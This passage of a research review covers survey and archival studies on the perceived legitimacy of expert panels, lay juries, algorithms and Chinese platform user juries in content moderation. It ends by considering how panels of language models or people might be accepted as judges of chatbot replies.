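The expert panel scored significantly higher than both the algorithm and the jury, which the researchers had expected to beat the experts. The panel's lead over contractors could be due to chance. A quarter of participants mentioned the experts' training. Thirty per cent worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26 per cent thought the vetting of jurors was too weak. Being seen as impartial wasn't enough to win trust. About half of participants thought the algorithm was the most impartial process, but a third thought it was the least trustworthy.

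Participants' opinions of the decision affected legitimacy scores far more than who had made it. Participants who completely agreed with the decision gave scores about 7.4 points higher than those who completely disagreed, four times the gap between the expert panel and the algorithm. Part of this effect comes from the measure itself, because one of its five questions asks whether people are satisfied with how the process handled the decision. But Pan and colleagues found consistent results when they analysed the questions separately.

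The expert panel did not clearly soften the effect of disagreement either. People who disliked a decision rated all four processes lower by similar amounts. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation*, a survey experiment with about 600 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan, also found that agreement with the outcome raised legitimacy more consistently than any other factor.

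If most people who read the verdict on the assisted-dying reply agree with it, they may rate the panel highly even if its procedure was poor. Anyone who wants to know whether the procedure leads people to accept the verdict should therefore look at the ratings from people who disagree with it.

### Which juries Americans say they would accept

Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked participants to suppose that they disagreed with a jury's decision. The 3,000 participants matched the American population on key characteristics. Each person rated 20 imaginary juries that would decide whether online content was "harmfully misleading", using the same five kinds of question on a scale from 1 to 7. After every second jury, they chose which of the last two they would prefer.

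The researchers randomly varied who sat on the jury and whether the members discussed the content. Expert panels always had three members. Lay juries had 3, 30 or 3,000, and some had members who had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning. The table gives ratings, calculated from the researchers' estimates, for three-member panels that did not discuss the content. The laypeople on these panels had not taken the test. The table also includes three alternatives to a jury.

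| Who decides | Average legitimacy rating |
|---|---|
| Experts in the subject | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Professional journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced laypeople | 3.61 |
| Laypeople from a nationally representative pool | 3.45 |
| Users of the platform | 3.15 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| The head of the company | 2.79 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

Some lay juries were rated about as legitimate as experts. A nationally representative jury of 30 people who had passed the test and discussed the content scored 4.21, and a politically balanced one scored 4.15. Neither score differed significantly from that of three subject experts who judged separately. Discussion raised the experts' rating to about 4.33, but when participants had to choose between two juries, they picked these two lay juries as often as experts who discussed.

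Increasing a lay jury from 3 members to 30 raised its legitimacy rating, but increasing it from 30 to 3,000 did not raise the rating further. A random sample of 3,000 would still measure public opinion much more precisely, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points if opinion is evenly divided, compared with about 18 points for a sample of 30. An evaluator who needs a precise estimate of public opinion may therefore have to pay for many more raters than it takes to make the panel look legitimate.

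Discussion also raised the ratings of most juries, although it often fails to make panels more accurate and can hide dissent. The increase was much smaller for politically balanced juries, and the researchers' estimates imply almost no increase for a balanced jury of three without the knowledge test. Perhaps participants expected people from opposing parties to argue without making progress, but the researchers didn't ask them about this.

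Republicans and Democrats gave lay juries similar ratings, but Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, though still above basic lay juries. When lay juries had all the features that raised their ratings, Republicans preferred them to expert panels that held discussions. Democrats still preferred the experts, and independents rated the two about equally. These comparisons average ratings across the three kinds of expert, including journalists, who were less popular, so they don't show that Republicans would prefer a lay jury to a panel of doctors.

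Republicans also rated lay juries higher when their members had passed the knowledge test. Martel and colleagues infer that Republicans value expertise but distrust the people usually considered experts, perhaps because they suspect those people of political bias. If so, a company that wants both parties to accept its verdict on political replies might do better to choose ordinary people who pass a knowledge test than to hire well-known professionals.

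Because everyone imagined disagreeing with the decision, the survey can't show how much the choice of jury matters compared with the outcome. Participants also never saw an actual decision. In Pan and colleagues' survey, whose participants did, the gap between experts and the algorithm covered 9 per cent of the scale's range, compared with 20 per cent in this one. The two surveys differ in other ways, but people may pay more attention to a jury's make-up when they have nothing else to judge by.

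### User juries on Chinese platforms

Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, began using juries of users in 2012. *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo's Community-driven Content Moderation System* (Zhao and Hu, 2025) analysed 11 million of Weibo's public case records. When a user reported a post, Weibo could rule on the report itself, dismiss it, ignore it or send it to a jury. Jurors had 24 hours to vote separately and write a reason.

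More than 76,000 people had served on Weibo's juries by the end of 2021. By Zhao and Hu's count, juries sided with the person who made the report in about 96 per cent of cases. They suggest that Weibo used these one-sided votes to endorse decisions that might otherwise have caused discontent. Weibo sent juries 2.3 per cent of the cases reported by one person, excluding those it ignored, but 37.8 per cent of those reported by more than three.

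The records can't show Weibo's motives. Jurors did not always side with the person who reported the post. In cases of verbal abuse, the reported user won 2.7 per cent of the time when a jury decided and 0.23 per cent of the time when Weibo decided. Weibo chose which cases went to juries, so the difference may be due to the cases rather than the jurors.

The jurors' written reasons became less informative over time. The most common one, "Decide.", appears more than 1.2 million times, and in 2013 a growing number of jurors entered only a space or a punctuation mark. People who joined later put in less effort from the start. Zhao and Hu interpret these patterns as declining motivation, though the work also became more repetitive as verbal abuse and harassment came to dominate the cases. Weibo suspended the system in 2014 for unclear reasons and revived it in 2021 with a smaller role for users.

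*The Effects and Non-Effects of Social Sanctions from User Jury-Based Content Moderation* examined how Weibo users behaved after a jury had judged them, using the fact that some happened to get stricter jurors than others. On average, sanctions led to a large but brief drop in offensive language. The study found no such drop among women, whose juries were mostly male. This is only indirect evidence about legitimacy, because people may change their behaviour to avoid another penalty without accepting the verdict. But it gives some reason to think that people take a verdict less seriously when the jury comes mostly from another group.

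Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, asks users to help decide whether it should recommend a video. Caixin Global's *How Millions of Douyin Users Decide What Stays and What Disappears* (2025) reports 5.96 million participants. It also reports that the system struggles with ambiguous cases, and that users are often unsure whether a video is credible and get little guidance on how to check.

For *Digital Jurors*, Yu (2025) interviewed 15 jurors from Douyin and Weibo. Civic duty motivated the jurors, but the system also turned moderation partly into entertainment, or into small unpaid tasks done in the hope of a later reward. Yu argues that the juries have limited democratic legitimacy because their members vote without deliberating.

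Qiu and Luo (2026), in *Regulation by users*, also interviewed people involved in Douyin's system and observed how it worked. They found that the user moderators saw themselves as the platform's custodians but did regulatory work for Douyin without adequate pay or recognition. Shang (2026), in *Shifting platform governance*, judged a similar committee on the video platform Bilibili more favourably, describing it as more accessible, transparent and collaborative. Shang based this on a walkthrough of the app, which can show how open a procedure is but not whether users who lose a case accept the result.

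Weibo's experience suggests that an evaluator should watch for fading effort among long-serving raters. If a company publishes its raters' reasons to show that they took the task seriously, a long list of one-word answers would indicate that they didn't.

### From people's posts to AI replies

Neither Pan and colleagues nor Martel and colleagues asked about panels of language models, or panels that combine models with people. In both surveys, the closest option was a single, generic computer algorithm, which scored well below experts. Martel and colleagues collected their answers in mid-2023, and opinions of AI may have changed since. They cite an experiment in which people trusted AI much more after GPT-4 argued with them about a conspiracy theory. Participants might also rate an unexplained algorithm differently from several named models that publish their reasons.

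Human oversight might make a panel of models more acceptable. Of the participants in Pan and colleagues' survey who considered the algorithm the most trustworthy process, a quarter supported it only if it was built fairly, 11 per cent only if its decisions were checked and 7 per cent only if people could appeal to a human. These answers came from fewer than 30 people, none of whom had seen such a system at work.

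Designers could also have a respected human panel set the standard and train a model to follow it, much as jury learning predicts the votes of chosen raters. Martel and colleagues suggest this could give an algorithm some of the panel's legitimacy, but they did not test it. People who would accept a verdict from 30 laypeople may not accept a model's prediction of that verdict.

People may demand fewer safeguards for judging a chatbot than for moderating a person's post, because a low fairness score for a chatbot does not restrict what anyone can say. However, respondents to Martel and colleagues' survey rated the head of the company about as legitimate as a coin flip. Companies whose own models grade their chatbots may face similar distrust, though the survey asked about a chief executive ruling on other people's posts.

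*Deliberating the Algorithmic Future* describes a jury that did consider AI. A representative sample of Brussels residents discussed how people should develop and use an imaginary system for sharing out electricity during a shortage, which is a different task from grading a chatbot's replies.

An evaluator could test acceptance directly by adapting Pan and colleagues' experiment. Participants would read the reply on assisted dying and a randomly chosen verdict of "fair" or "unfair". The evaluator would randomly attribute the verdict to three models, twelve people or a mixed panel, and tell participants afterwards that it was invented. Ratings from people who disagreed with the verdict would show which panel they were most willing to accept, and the evaluator could check whether this differed between supporters and opponents of legalisation.
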